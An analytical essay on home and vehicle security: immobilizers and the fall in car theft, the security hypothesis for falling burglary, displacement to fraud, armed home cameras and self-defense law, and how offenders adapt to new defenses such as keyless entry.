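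General Motors began fitting immobilizers in 1986, starting with models that thieves favored. Farrell compared these models with similar American ones without immobilizers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, yearly thefts of new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000 among the protected models, but only from 4.5 to 4.3 among the others. Theft in the second group should have risen if most thieves had just switched from a Chevrolet Camaro to a Ford Mustang. However, thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose after General Motors and Ford protected the models most at risk, which Farrell interprets as partial displacement.

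Vehicle theft in the United States fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2020, and Farrell credits immobilizers with the entire decline. Other researchers are more cautious. An earlier American study, cited by Farrell, found that the theft rate fell by 49% between 1990 and 2007 while the number of cars without immobilizers fell by only 19%. Farrell answers that manufacturers protected the most frequently stolen models first, so a small number of immobilizers prevented many thefts.

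In Australia, thefts of old and new cars fell together, and one analysis credited immobilizers with about half of the decline. Farrell responds that an Australian program also put immobilizers in older cars. The Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates Australian immobilizers "Effective" because thieves stole fewer cars with them than without them. Thieves switching from protected to unprotected cars would widen that difference, so it doesn't show how much total theft fell.

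The American comparison is good evidence that immobilizers protected the cars that had them. It doesn't show what else was reducing car theft in the same years, so crediting immobilizers with the whole national decline seems too confident.

### The security hypothesis

Burglary, car theft and many other crimes have fallen in most rich countries since the early 1990s. The security hypothesis is that more and better security caused much of that fall. Its main proponents include the criminologists Graham Farrell, Nick Tilley and Andromachi Tseloni.

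Tseloni and colleagues tested it on burglary in England and Wales, where the number of burglaries and attempts fell by 64% between 1993 and 2011/12. They set out patterns that should appear if security had caused the fall, and found several of them:

- Security spread. The share of homes with window locks rose from just under half in 1992 to 87% in 2009/10, and more homes had the combinations of locks and lights that seem to work best.
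- Homes without any security became rarer, and their risk of burglary rose relative to that of other homes.
- Burglaries in which the offender forced a way in fell, while those in which he did not need to force anything didn't.
- Completed burglaries began to fall in 1993, but attempts did not fall until 1997. This could mean that burglars kept trying for a few years before many of them gave up.

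The difference between forced and unforced entry is the most persuasive of these. If burglary had fallen because there were fewer burglars, both kinds of entry should have fallen. Better locks would reduce only forced entry, because a lock makes no difference when someone leaves the door open.

The relative risk at homes without security may have risen because burglars moved to them as other homes became harder to enter, which would be displacement. The rise may also reflect selection bias again, if cautious and better-off households bought locks first. Either could happen even if the locks did little to reduce burglary overall.

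The timing of attempts only partly fits the hypothesis. Burglars got in on 53% of their attempts in 1997, but by the mid-2000s they succeeded about 60% of the time, close to the 1981 rate. So by then the main change was that fewer people were trying. Years of failure could explain that, but so could anything else that reduced the number of burglars.

Criminologists have proposed many other explanations for the fall in crime, at least 17 in all, including more imprisonment, better policing, aging populations, less childhood exposure to lead and the decline of heroin use among young people. Stolen televisions and video recorders also became worth less as new ones got cheaper, which lowers *V* in the burglar's calculation even if locks stay the same. Explanations based on American laws or policing do not easily account for similar declines in other countries.

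Supporters of the security hypothesis see an advantage in its ability to explain why some crimes, such as phone theft and online crime, rose as new opportunities appeared. But this also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because supporters can attribute any fall in a crime to better security and any rise to new opportunities. The hypothesis is most convincing where researchers predicted a specific pattern, such as the difference between forced and unforced entry, and then found it.

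Farrell suggests that car immobilizers may have reduced burglary and violence too, instead of pushing offenders toward them. Stealing a car used to be an easy first crime, and teenagers who got away with it often went on to others. Immobilizers may have stopped many of them from starting. If so, offending should fall first among people who were teenagers when cars became hard to steal, and later among older age groups as that generation ages.

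By 2012, only about one home in 20 in England and Wales had no security device. The spread of ordinary locks and lights may have helped to cut burglary by nearly two thirds, but households still suffered around 700,000 burglaries and attempts a year, a number that had barely changed since 2004/05.

### Burglars who turn to other crimes

When immobilizers made it hard to steal a car without its key, some thieves began stealing keys from showrooms, changing rooms, jackets in restaurants and the owners' homes, according to van Ours and Vollaard. Protecting cars therefore caused some burglaries. About ten years later, thieves learned to reprogram the electronics and start a car without its key.

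Burglary for car keys can be worse for the victim than the car theft it replaces, because it brings the thief into the house, perhaps while the family is asleep. The Dutch economists had only anecdotal evidence of how many thieves changed methods, but it suggested that a minority did. In England and Wales, total burglary fell steeply while immobilizers were spreading, so there were too few key burglaries to reverse the trend.

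Home drones could push thieves out of the house and toward the car, the garden or the owner on the way home. Robbery would be the most worrying replacement for burglary, but the British totals show no sign of it so far. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) reports that police in England and Wales recorded 57,193 robberies of personal property in the year to June 2026, 7% fewer than the year before. Nelson (2026) notes in *Lawless Britain* that robbery in the national crime survey also fell, from 65,000 to a record low of 54,000.

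Theft from outside homes, by contrast, is rising, and it drove a 27% increase in what the ONS calls "other household theft," to about 833,000 incidents. Parcels left on doorsteps are an obvious target, and an indoor drone doesn't protect them. But people now have far more parcels delivered than they did when burglary was at its peak, so parcel theft could have grown even if no burglars had switched to it. The number stolen per 1,000 deliveries would be more useful than the total.

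### Did burglars become fraudsters?

Fraud is now the most common property crime in the British survey. The ONS estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11%, and 2.7 million thefts of all kinds. Police there recorded about a quarter of a million burglaries in the year to March 2025. Computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses, rose by 23% to 817,000 incidents, but that was still less than half the number in the year to March 2017.

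The criminologists Stefano Caneppele and Marcelo Aebi have argued that crime may have fallen less than it appears, because offending moved online, where police statistics miss most of it. If they are right, home security could have helped to reduce burglary while online crime took its place.

The British figures limit how much of the fall this can explain. The survey's headline total for the year to June 2026 is 9.7 million crimes, of which 5.3 million are fraud or computer misuse and 4.4 million are other crimes. Nelson reports that crime excluding fraud has fallen by 78% since its peak in 1995, which implies a peak of about 20 million crimes a year and a fall of over 15 million. Even if there had been no fraud or computer misuse in 1995, and each of the 5.3 million had replaced a crime of another kind, they would account for only about a third of that fall.

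These counts ignore how much harm each crime does, and they leave out crimes against businesses.

The timing does not suggest that burglars switched to fraud in large numbers, either. Burglary fell most steeply between 1997 and 2001/02, before most people banked or shopped online. The survey's comparable fraud figures start only in the year to March 2017, so nobody can use them to compare the two trends during that steep fall.

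The two crimes also require different skills. A burglar has to know a neighborhood, get into a house and find a buyer for a laptop. An online fraudster has to get card details or talk people into sending money, then move the money through bank accounts before anyone stops it. Impulsive burglars would find it hard to switch to fraud. A fraudster can also work from another country and contact thousands of people in an afternoon, so a small number of offenders who never burgled a house could commit millions of frauds.

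Replacement is easier to imagine from one generation to the next. Teenagers who might have started with burglary in 1990 may start with online fraud in 2026, even though few adult burglars ever made the switch. But once banking and shopping moved online, fraud would probably have grown even without better locks.

### Telling fewer offenders from different offenses

Crime totals don't track individuals, so they can't show whether burglars have quit or switched to other crimes. Researchers could follow people with burglary convictions for several years and compare those living where protection spreads early with those living where it spreads late. If protection makes burglars quit, their arrests for all crimes should fall. If they switch, their arrests for burglary should fall while their arrests for robbery, shoplifting or fraud rise.

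Arrest records would miss most fraud, since police catch few fraudsters. Researchers could fill some of the gap by asking burglars in confidential interviews where their money came from in the past month. Income is a better measure than the number of crimes, because one successful fraud might replace 20 burglaries. If burglars' total criminal income falls and they aren't committing more violent crimes, protection has probably reduced predation, even if they shoplift a little more.

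For crimes that happen near home, researchers could use the two-lottery drone trial described earlier and count street robberies, car thefts and stolen parcels as well as burglaries. For online fraud, they would have to compare neighborhoods by where the offenders live, since the victims could be anywhere. They could also compare people by year of birth to see whether crime changes between generations. If teenagers in well-protected areas commit fewer burglaries but more frauds than teenagers elsewhere, the new generation has switched from burglary to fraud. If they commit less of both, fewer of them are becoming offenders.

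## Home defenses that can injure an intruder

Locks and immobilizers block a thief, and Ring's drone lights and films him, but none of them can hurt him. Some inventors want to sell home devices that shoot. A burglar deciding whether to break in would then also weigh the chance of being hit, multiplied by how much he minds being hit.

The thief in the earlier arithmetic expects to gain $250 at an ordinary house and has an alternative worth $100. Suppose a device hits half of all intruders, and being hit is as bad for him as losing $400. His expected gain falls to $50, which is less than his alternative, so he stays away. But the unarmed drone in that example already left him with an expected loss of $200, so arming it would not have changed his decision. Force only makes a difference with intruders whom cameras, alarms and locks don't stop. An armed device should therefore be judged by how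 many more crimes it prevents than the same device without a weapon, and by how many people it injures.

### A camera that fires paintballs

The best-known armed device for homes is the PaintCam Eve, from a Slovenian company. Knutsson describes how it is meant to work in *AI-powered home security camera system strikes back with paintballs and tear gas*. The owner uses an app to tell the camera which faces are welcome. The camera warns any stranger it detects, then fires paintballs or tear gas if he doesn't leave. If the stranger is with someone the camera recognizes, it asks the owner whether to shoot. The paint is also supposed to mark the intruder, which might help the police find him.

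The company started a Kickstarter campaign in April 2024, with early prices from $1,275 to $1,920, and 57 people pledged about $80,000. PaintCam then moved to Indiegogo, another crowdfunding site, where it gained three more backers and estimated that the camera would ship in December 2024. In November 2025 the campaign page still listed the camera as a prototype, and there is no sign that any backer has received one.

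### Do guns at home deter burglars?

No armed cameras are in use, so the nearest evidence comes from armed householders. In a 1982 survey of 1,823 American prisoners, 74% agreed that burglars avoid occupied houses partly because they fear being shot. It is less clear how often burglars meet an armed householder. *The Effects of Gun Prevalence on Burglary* (Cook and Ludwig, 2002) compares two estimates. Data from the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large federal survey, imply that householders used a gun against an intruder about 32,000 times a year, or in one of every 30 burglaries of occupied homes. A telephone survey produced an estimate of 503,000, or about half of those burglaries, but only 22 of its 5,238 respondents reported such an incident, and five of the 22 accounted for nearly half of the total. Cook and Ludwig have more faith in the lower figure.

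If burglars can't tell which homes have a gun, gun owners may protect their neighbors too, as hidden LoJack trackers protected other people's cars. But guns also attract burglars, because they are valuable, portable and easy to sell. Cook and Ludwig tried to find out which effect was larger. They estimated how common guns were in each county from the share of suicides that involved one, and compared those estimates with nearly 330,000 responses to the federal survey from 1994 to 1998.

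Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, a household's risk of burglary over six months was about 1.92% instead of 1.80%. In state police records from 1977 to 1998, burglary also rose after gun ownership rose. Somebody was at home in 22% of burglaries, and this percentage hardly varied with gun ownership, so burglars in places with more guns do not seem to have tried harder to avoid people.

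Cook and Ludwig's preferred explanation is that burglars were after the guns, but their own figures suggest this doesn't fully explain the increase in burglary. A 10-point increase in their measure of gun ownership raised the chance that a burglar stole a gun by one percentage point. At the average value of stolen guns in one Maryland county, that adds about $6 to what a burglar can expect to steal, which seems too little to raise burglary by nearly 7% unless burglars often know who owns a gun. The same method linked guns to lower use of public transportation. Guns are unlikely to cause that, so counties with more guns may differ in some other way that also affects burglary.

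David Kopel, who writes in favor of gun rights, had already argued the opposite in a 2001 article. According to a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the article credits high gun ownership in the United States with deterring burglars from entering occupied homes. Some comparisons had found that the share of burglaries in which someone was home was four or five times as high in Britain as in the United States. Cook and Ludwig compared figures from the same year, 1998, and found that it was only about twice as high. They also noted that American courts punished burglars more reliably and severely, which might make burglars more careful regardless of gun ownership.

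In *Comment on "The Effects of Gun Prevalence on Burglary"*, Kopel (2003) suggested that both sides could be right. Guns may make most American burglars avoid occupied homes, while a reckless minority seeks out homes with guns to steal. Kopel also objected that the study left out counties with fewer than 100,000 people, where the police are far away and a gun may matter more. He added that a wave of burglaries may lead people to buy guns in the same year. His objection that the study ignored crime rates in each area is weaker, because Cook and Ludwig had tried adding local rates of car theft and larceny, and their results hardly changed.

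The study is better evidence that guns don't greatly reduce burglary in populous counties than that they increase it. It may also understate how much an armed machine could reduce burglary. A householder's gun threatens a burglar only when someone is home to use it, and most burglars choose a time when nobody is. When the house is empty, the gun is something to steal. An armed camera could threaten a burglar even then, and a paintball gun fixed to a wall isn't worth much to a thief.

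### Wider rights to use lethal force

A change in the law can also make armed resistance more likely. English common law required people to retreat from an attacker, if they safely could, before using lethal force, except in their own homes. Between 2000 and 2010, 21 American states removed this duty in at least some places outside the home. Eighteen of these laws protected people from lawsuits over justified force, and 13 presumed that the defender's fear of death or serious injury was reasonable.

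*Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?* (Cheng and Hoekstra, 2013) compared these states with others in the same region and found no fall in burglary, robbery or aggravated assault. Its preferred estimate for burglary is a 2% increase, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a decrease of more than about 2%. But homicides rose by about 8%, or 600 a year across the 21 states. Police may have recorded some justified killings as murders, but Cheng and Hoekstra thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that this accounted for the whole increase.

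The economist Chandler McClellan and a colleague used death records instead of police data. Vital City's *Stand Your Ground Laws and Women's Safety* reports that they found about 30 additional homicides a month and no detectable reduction in burglary, robbery or assault. However, the economist John Lott reported in a 2010 book that similar laws passed from 1977 through 2005 had reduced murder and other violent crime.

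The test is weaker for burglary because people could generally stand their ground at home even before these laws, so a burglar's risk of being shot may have barely changed. A street robber's risk should have risen more, but robbery did not fall either.

### Guns in public

Lott and David Mustard made the most influential case for deterrence in 1997. They studied "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-handgun permit to almost any adult who asks. Because criminals can't tell who is carrying a hidden gun, these laws should in theory deter crime against everyone. Using data on every American county from 1977 through 1992, Lott and Mustard concluded that the laws reduced violent crime.

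In *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, Ayres and Donohue (2002) extended the county data to 1997 and the state data to 1999. In most states, the county data showed more crime after the law than would have been expected without it. Robbery, which should be among the easiest crimes to deter this way, had risen or stayed the same. Small changes in the statistical model produced large changes in the results. They credited Lott and Mustard with showing that the laws had not caused the bloodbath some opponents feared.

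Later studies have mostly found that the laws increase violence. *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 47 large cities from 1979 to 2019. Because the laws took effect in different years in different states, it compares cities that had them with cities that did not. It estimates that violent crime with guns rose by 29% and the value of stolen guns by 35%, although the evidence for the increase in theft was weaker (*p* = 0.06). The share of violent crimes that police solved fell by 13%.

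The size of these effects is uncertain. Only 11 of the 47 cities never had such a law during the period, and eight of those are in California, so anything else that reduced crime in California would make the laws look worse. The estimates also changed when *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* expanded the study to 217 cities. In cities averaging more than 250,000 people, all violent crime rose by 20%, compared with about 13% in the 47-city version. Gun theft rose by 50%, and the share of violent crimes solved fell by 9%. The published article, *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?* (2025), calls gun theft a likely cause of the increase and treats the evidence about the police as more tentative.

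The research organization RAND regularly reviews research on gun policy. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) concludes that both shall-issue laws and laws removing the duty to retreat increase firearm violence, and RAND gives this evidence its highest rating. In the final scheduled edition of the review, based on 207 studies, RAND (2026) warns that many questions about gun policy still lack rigorous research.

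A camera bolted to a wall would avoid much of this harm, because a thief can't take it from a parked car and its owner can't draw it during an argument in traffic. But criminals may still respond to it as they do when they expect armed resistance.

### A machine can't fear for its life

In October 1992 Yoshihiro Hattori, a 16-year-old Japanese exchange student in Louisiana, went to the wrong house while looking for a Halloween party. His costume apparently frightened the woman who answered the door, and she called to her husband, Rodney Peairs, to get his gun. Peairs shouted "freeze," which Hattori seems not to have understood, and shot him dead. A jury acquitted Peairs of manslaughter, but a judge later awarded Hattori's parents more than $650,000.

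A machine might handle a suspected intruder better than a frightened person would. It does not panic and can wait, so it could repeat a warning in another language, lock a door or call someone. If a burglar attacks it, the owner loses a camera. The law forgives some mistakes people make in fear because a person who waits too long may die.

A machine's mistakes are harder to excuse than a person's. Florida's self-defense law presumes that a person was afraid, but a camera can't feel fear, and an owner watching on a phone from another city was in no danger. The owner has a better argument if someone was asleep upstairs, but only if the intruder threatened that person, and a stranger's face in the hallway doesn't prove that he did.

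### The shotgun in the farmhouse

American courts have usually ruled against people who set traps for thieves. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward Briney said he did it "because I was mad and tired of being tormented." He first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion.

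A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot blew away part of his leg. Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and paid a $50 fine. A jury ordered the Brineys to pay him $30,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the award.

The court relied on the rule that an owner may not use a device to inflict force he couldn't lawfully use in person. He can't shoot a thief merely to protect his property, so he can't set a gun to do it, and a warning sign would not make it legal. The rule does allow reasonable force that is unlikely to cause serious injury, and deadly force against an intruder who threatens someone's life. One judge dissented, arguing that the Brineys should be liable only if they had meant to seriously injure an intruder rather than scare him off.

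By this reasoning, an owner might be allowed to mark a burglar with paint. But a paintball to the eye can blind someone, and tear gas is more dangerous in a closed room than outdoors. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap for people that can cause serious injury, even if no one gets hurt. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) considers what *Katko* implies for robots. A court might treat a camera that recognizes faces and gives a warning more leniently than a wire on a doorknob, but an owner could not count on it.

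An armed machine would add the most deterrence in an empty house, where no one is home to frighten a burglar, but the law allows the least force there because the owner is only protecting property. When the family is home, the law may permit more force, but the machine has to distinguish a violent intruder from a thief who is trying to leave, and children may be in the line of fire.

Recent rules on armed machines deal mainly with drones and the police. Section 363 of the US FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bars people from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation agency's permission, but it does not cover a camera fixed to a house. In 2022 San Francisco banned its police from using robots to kill. The digital rights group EFF argued in 2026 that there was still no substantial regulation of when American police may use force with drones, and that companies' own policies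 were the main restraint. It also reported that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools that fall of drones that could crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him.

### Shooting the wrong person

Far more neighbors, couriers and children approach a house than burglars. Suppose ten innocent people approach each day, and a device misidentifies one in 100,000 of them as an intruder. It would wrongly confront someone about once every 27 years. If the house is broken into once every 50 years, the device would confront nearly twice as many innocent people as intruders, even if it detected every burglar.

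The table shows how much the result depends on the error rate and the amount of crime. The last column uses the earlier national figure of about six recorded burglaries a year per 1,000 households, or one per home every 167 years.

| Innocent people misjudged | Years between wrongful confrontations | Innocent people per intruder, with a break-in every 50 years | Innocent people per intruder, with a break-in every 167 years |
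|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 274 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Deterrence worsens the ratio of innocent people to intruders. If the device scares off half of all burglars before they reach the house, it confronts an intruder only once a century but makes as many mistakes with everyone else. At an error rate of one in 100,000, it would confront nearly four innocent people for every intruder.

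A million such homes, each broken into once every 50 years on average, would have 20,000 break-ins a year. Even if the threat of being shot prevented all of them, the devices would wrongly confront 36,500 people a year. If an unarmed device already stopped half of the break-ins, arming it could prevent at most 10,000 more, with at least three and a half wrongful confrontations for each. That trade is very hard to defend if the device can kill or blind, though some people might accept it if the worst outcome were a bruise and a ruined shirt, or if the warning sent nearly everyone away before the device fired.

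The error rate may also be much higher than average for some people. A face recognition system might almost never mistake a familiar neighbor for a stranger, but repeatedly misidentify a courier in a motorcycle helmet or a child in a Halloween mask. Someone with poor hearing may not respond to the warning. In one earlier trap case that the Iowa court cited, a shoe repair shop owner's spring gun killed a policeman who opened the shop's unlocked door. In another, a spring gun at a chili stand killed a boy.

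Kopel cites an estimate that about 98% of burglar alarm activations are false. Pets and faulty sensors cause many of these, so better cameras should prevent a lot of them. But a false alarm mostly wastes police time, whereas an armed device could injure someone by mistake, so it has to be far more accurate to be acceptable.

An owner could greatly reduce encounters with innocent people by arming the device only indoors and only while nobody is home. Suppose someone with a good reason, such as a relative, a plumber or a firefighter, enters the empty house once a month. At one error in 100,000, the device would wrongly confront one of them about every 8,300 years. But that error rate is unrealistic here, because these visitors are strangers inside a locked house, which is what the device is designed to detect. At one error in 1,000, it would wrongly confront someone every 83 years. In a home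 with a break-in every 50 years, that is about six mistakes for every ten intruders.

The owner could check the video before the device fires, as PaintCam planned for cases where a stranger was with someone the camera recognized. This should prevent many mistakes, but the device could then fire only when the owner was available to check.

### Would burglars arm themselves?

In the 1982 prison survey, half of the prisoners who had used a gun in their crime said the possibility of meeting an armed victim was very important in their decision to use it, and another 12% called it somewhat important. *Does Defensive Gun Use Deter Crime?* (2024) found that violent crime and injuries were more common where people used guns in self-defense more often. Donohue, Oktay and colleagues suggest in the paper that armed citizens give criminals both a reason to get guns and more chances to do so. But people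 may also arm themselves because crime is high, so this pattern alone can't show which came first.

Cheng and Hoekstra tested whether criminals became more violent after the self-defense laws passed. Killings that seemed to be part of another felony rose by around 20% in most of their estimates, but the increase disappeared when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. They found no clear evidence that robbers became more likely to use a gun.

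A burglar can use a gun to threaten a householder into handing over jewelry, but he has less reason to bring one against a camera-guided paintball gun, because threats won't stop it. Goggles and a raincoat would protect him from the paintballs, cost less than a gun, and bring a shorter sentence. The danger is greater if he can't tell what is shooting at him. If he is hit in the dark, he may think a person has fired a real gun and, if he is armed, shoot toward the bedrooms.

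Armed machines could also change which houses burglars choose. Burglars prefer empty homes, where nobody gets hurt, because they fear meeting an armed householder. But sensible owners will switch off a paintball gun while children and guests are walking around, and leave it on when they go out. A burglar who learns this has a reason to come while the family is home.

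## How offenders adapt to new defenses

A burglar can adapt to a paintball gun that guards a home by learning when it is off and coming then. Thieves have long studied new defenses. In Victorian times, an American bank burglar named George Bliss bought combination locks as they came on the market to see how they worked. He then invented a small wire device to hide inside a bank's lock. When he came back for it a night or two later, the marks on it helped him work out the combination.

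Ekblom, then a researcher at Britain's Home Office, argued in *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997) that offenders and designers evolve against each other, like predators and prey or bacteria and antibiotics. Designers make a better lock, some thieves learn to beat it, and designers respond. He concluded that every preventive measure will eventually become obsolete.

Owners and offenders can settle into a balance for a while, when owners don't want to spend more on security or give up more privacy and offenders don't want to take more trouble or risk. In nature such a balance can last a very long time, but in crime new products keep upsetting it. In Ekblom's example, small shops with staff behind a counter prevented nearly all theft for decades. Supermarkets then put the goods within everyone's reach, and sold so much that their owners tolerated the extra theft for some years before hiring store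 detectives and installing electronic detectors.

Ekblom also describes a common sequence in which a new product goes on sale with little protection, thieves steal it in large numbers (a "crime harvest"), and the manufacturer then adds protection.

The claim that every defense becomes obsolete is hard to test because it sets no time limit. A lock that thieves take 40 years to learn to beat has still protected property for decades. Offenders also sometimes fail to keep up, and Ekblom cites a history of safecracking that ends with the trade almost extinct.

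### Discovery, spread and replacement

How long a defense stays effective depends on how quickly someone finds a way around it, how quickly other offenders learn the method, and how quickly owners get equipment that blocks it.

Offenders can often copy a method for defeating a new defense, even if it may take a skilled person to discover it. Ekblom points out that a few determined professionals can do the research for a much larger number of amateurs. The many impulsive burglars in the American prison survey would probably never study a drone's weaknesses, but they might use a trick that a friend showed them.

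Owners usually replace vulnerable products slowly. Ekblom puts the half-life of the British car fleet at ten years, so if a manufacturer fixes a weakness only in new cars, about half of the old ones will still be on the road after ten years and a quarter after 20. He therefore advised designers in 1997 to make products that owners could upgrade, as they already could with computer software.

### Keyless cars

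Immobilizers had led some thieves to steal keys, but keyless entry later made that unnecessary. A keyless car unlocks and starts when it detects the owner's key fob nearby, and thieves found ways to copy or extend the fob's signal. Thieves had already defeated early remote locking, which sent the same code every time, by recording the code. Manufacturers responded by switching to codes that change with each use.

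Manufacturers introduced the weakness when they added a new convenience to cars that were already well protected. Supermarkets similarly gave up the security of counter service when they let customers take goods from the shelves themselves. Home equipment could become less secure in the same way if owners want doors they can open by phone for couriers and dog walkers.

Vehicle theft in the UK has climbed since about 2014, after two decades of decline, according to *Vehicle crime then and now* by NVCRP, a British police partnership. The report draws on research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense and security think tank. The national crime survey estimated that 96,000 vehicles were stolen in England and Wales in the year to June 2025, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year*. That was 4,000 fewer than the year before but two thirds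 more than the 58,000 in 2016–17.

Auto Express' *Car owners warned as keyless thefts continue to soar* cites a survey in which thieves manipulated the fob's signal in 58% of car thefts in the year to March 2024. If that share applies to about 100,000 thefts, thieves took around 58,000 vehicles this way and 42,000 by other methods. Keyless theft could therefore account for the entire increase in car thefts since 2016–17.

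The method has spread partly because the equipment is for sale. Gangs can reportedly buy it online for more than £20,000, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k*. If a gang makes £2,000 from each car, it recovers that cost after about ten cars, but a teenager who steals a car just to get home won't buy the equipment. Ekblom had suggested that better prevention might be dividing criminals into skilled specialists and unskilled generalists.

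Britain has tried to make the devices used in keyless car theft harder to get. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reports that a law passed in April 2026 creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying them. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's guide, listed the measure among those that needed further steps before taking effect. Even if gangs often evade the ban, it could slow the spread of keyless theft by raising the price of the devices.

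Newer cars may also be harder to steal. CheckCarDetails' *Most Stolen Cars UK 2025* reports that 97% of the Toyota C-HRs stolen in 2025 were from the generation sold from 2016 to 2023, and 3% were the newer model with a different digital key. But far more of the older cars are on the road, so much of that difference would exist even if the new key had no effect.

Car theft has not returned to its level before the immobilizer. In May 2026, Thatcham Research, a British center that tests vehicle security, still described a long-term decline in theft, according to NFDA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 strengthens UK vehicle security* (2026). But the number of thefts may understate the losses if the remaining thieves choose more valuable cars. RUSI estimates that vehicle theft costs the UK about £1.77 billion a year, as Professional Security reports.

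### Kia and Hyundai

In the United States, Hyundai and Kia were slow to install immobilizers. Immobilizers were standard on 26% of their 2015 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research organization backed by insurers.

Before 2020, Hyundais and Kias had about as many theft claims as the average car. During the pandemic, people began posting social media videos showing how to steal them. Thefts of some models rose tenfold in three years, according to KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia’s new anti-theft software*. For the cars most at risk, theft claims at times exceeded 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars, while the average across all manufacturers stayed below three.

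In 2019 the cars on the road were as easy to steal as in 2022, but far fewer people knew how. Homes with a defense device could likewise have a low burglary rate for years because few burglars had learned the device's weakness, and the owners would have no way to tell that from good protection.

The low numbers of theft claims before 2020 also count against Farrell's view that immobilizers caused the entire fall in American car theft, since many of these cars had no immobilizer. They don't disprove it, because theft claims include stolen parts and belongings, which an immobilizer doesn't protect. Thieves may also have stopped trying to hot-wire modern cars because they assumed it wouldn't work.

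In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade that lets the car start only with a key in the ignition. The owner activates it by locking the doors with the fob. Upgraded cars get a window sticker to warn thieves. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) reports that 30% of eligible Hyundais and 28% of eligible Kias in the insurance data had the upgrade by the end of 2023.

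| Cars eligible for the upgrade | Hyundai | Kia |
|---|---|---|
| Theft claims, upgraded cars compared with others | 46% lower | 45% lower |
| Claims for theft of the whole car, upgraded cars compared with others | 52% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims, upgraded cars compared with others | 55% higher | 45% higher |
| Theft claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, December 2024 | nearly 11 | 10 |
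| Fall in theft claims since the mid-2023 peak | 71% | 68% |

The Highway Loss Data Institute adjusted the first three rows for differences such as model, location and driver. It could not adjust for how careful the owners were, and people who get an upgrade may also park more carefully. Thieves who saw the sticker and took another Kia instead would also have widened the difference between upgraded cars and the rest.

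However, claims for cars without the upgrade also fell. By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais had the upgrade. If it cut their claims by 46% and nothing else changed, total claims would have fallen by about 19%. They actually fell by 71%, so claims for the remaining cars must have dropped by roughly two thirds.

The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the upgrade and greater awareness of it deterred thieves from stealing both upgraded and non-upgraded cars, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But the theft craze began with videos and may have been fading anyway. The insurance data can't separate these explanations.

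The increase in vandalism probably results from failed thefts. Would-be thieves who don't notice the sticker, or don't believe it, damage the car before they discover that it won't start. The Dutch burglars who kept trying the new, stronger doors did much the same. A device that stops a burglar only after he has broken in doesn't prevent the damage to the door.

The upgrade still spread much faster than new cars would have replaced the old ones. If the old cars had a half-life of ten years, about 12% would have left the road in the 23 months it took to upgrade 41% of the Hyundais. An internet-connected drone that updates itself could get a fix within days.

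### Attacks on home equipment

Burglars can jam the signal that a wireless camera uses to send its video. In early 2024, police in Edina, Minnesota, suspected that burglars had jammed Wi-Fi in nine break-ins over about six months. Such cases are hard to count because a jammed camera may look afterward as if it just lost its connection. Cameras that are wired, or that also store video in their own memory, are less vulnerable. Ring's indoor drone is more vulnerable than most cameras because it can't navigate without Wi-Fi.

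Burglars could use their own drones to look for targets, but the evidence for this is thin. BLDGBLOG's *The Electromagnetic Fortification of the Suburbs* quotes a security expert who imagined a burglar sending a cheap drone to look through windows for pets and electronics. The expert was making a prediction and described no actual burglary.

If scouting became cheaper, more homes in a neighborhood would need drones before burglars gave up on it. The burglar who paid $5 to check each house gave up once about 97% of homes had a defensive drone. If a scouting drone cut that cost to $1, he would continue until about 99% did. But a drone hovering at a window attracts attention, and a burglar who acts on impulse is unlikely to bring one.

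An offender who hacks a home security camera can use it to gather information. Ekblom noted an early version of this problem in apartment blocks where residents could watch the entrance on their televisions. Residents could look out for strangers, but a dishonest one could also see which neighbor had just gone out. Since burglars fear finding somebody at home, a live view from inside the house could be very useful to them.

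In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that attackers had broken into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers of Ring, a home camera company, in 2019 and early 2020. Some watched people in their homes and used the camera's loudspeaker to threaten or insult them. The case was about privacy and harassment, so it doesn't show that burglars used the cameras to choose houses. Ring made a second login step compulsory in 2020, which strengthened every account without anyone having to buy a new camera.

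### One flaw in a million homes

A burglar who gets past one window lock still has to deal with the next house's lock. A software flaw is different because it exists in every copy of the product. If it costs *F* to find and brings in *v* at each home, it pays for itself after

*n = F/v*

homes. A flaw that costs $500,000 to find and yields $500 a home pays after 1,000 homes, however many millions the same product protects. Selling more of the product doesn't raise *n*, and it makes it easier to find 1,000 homes.

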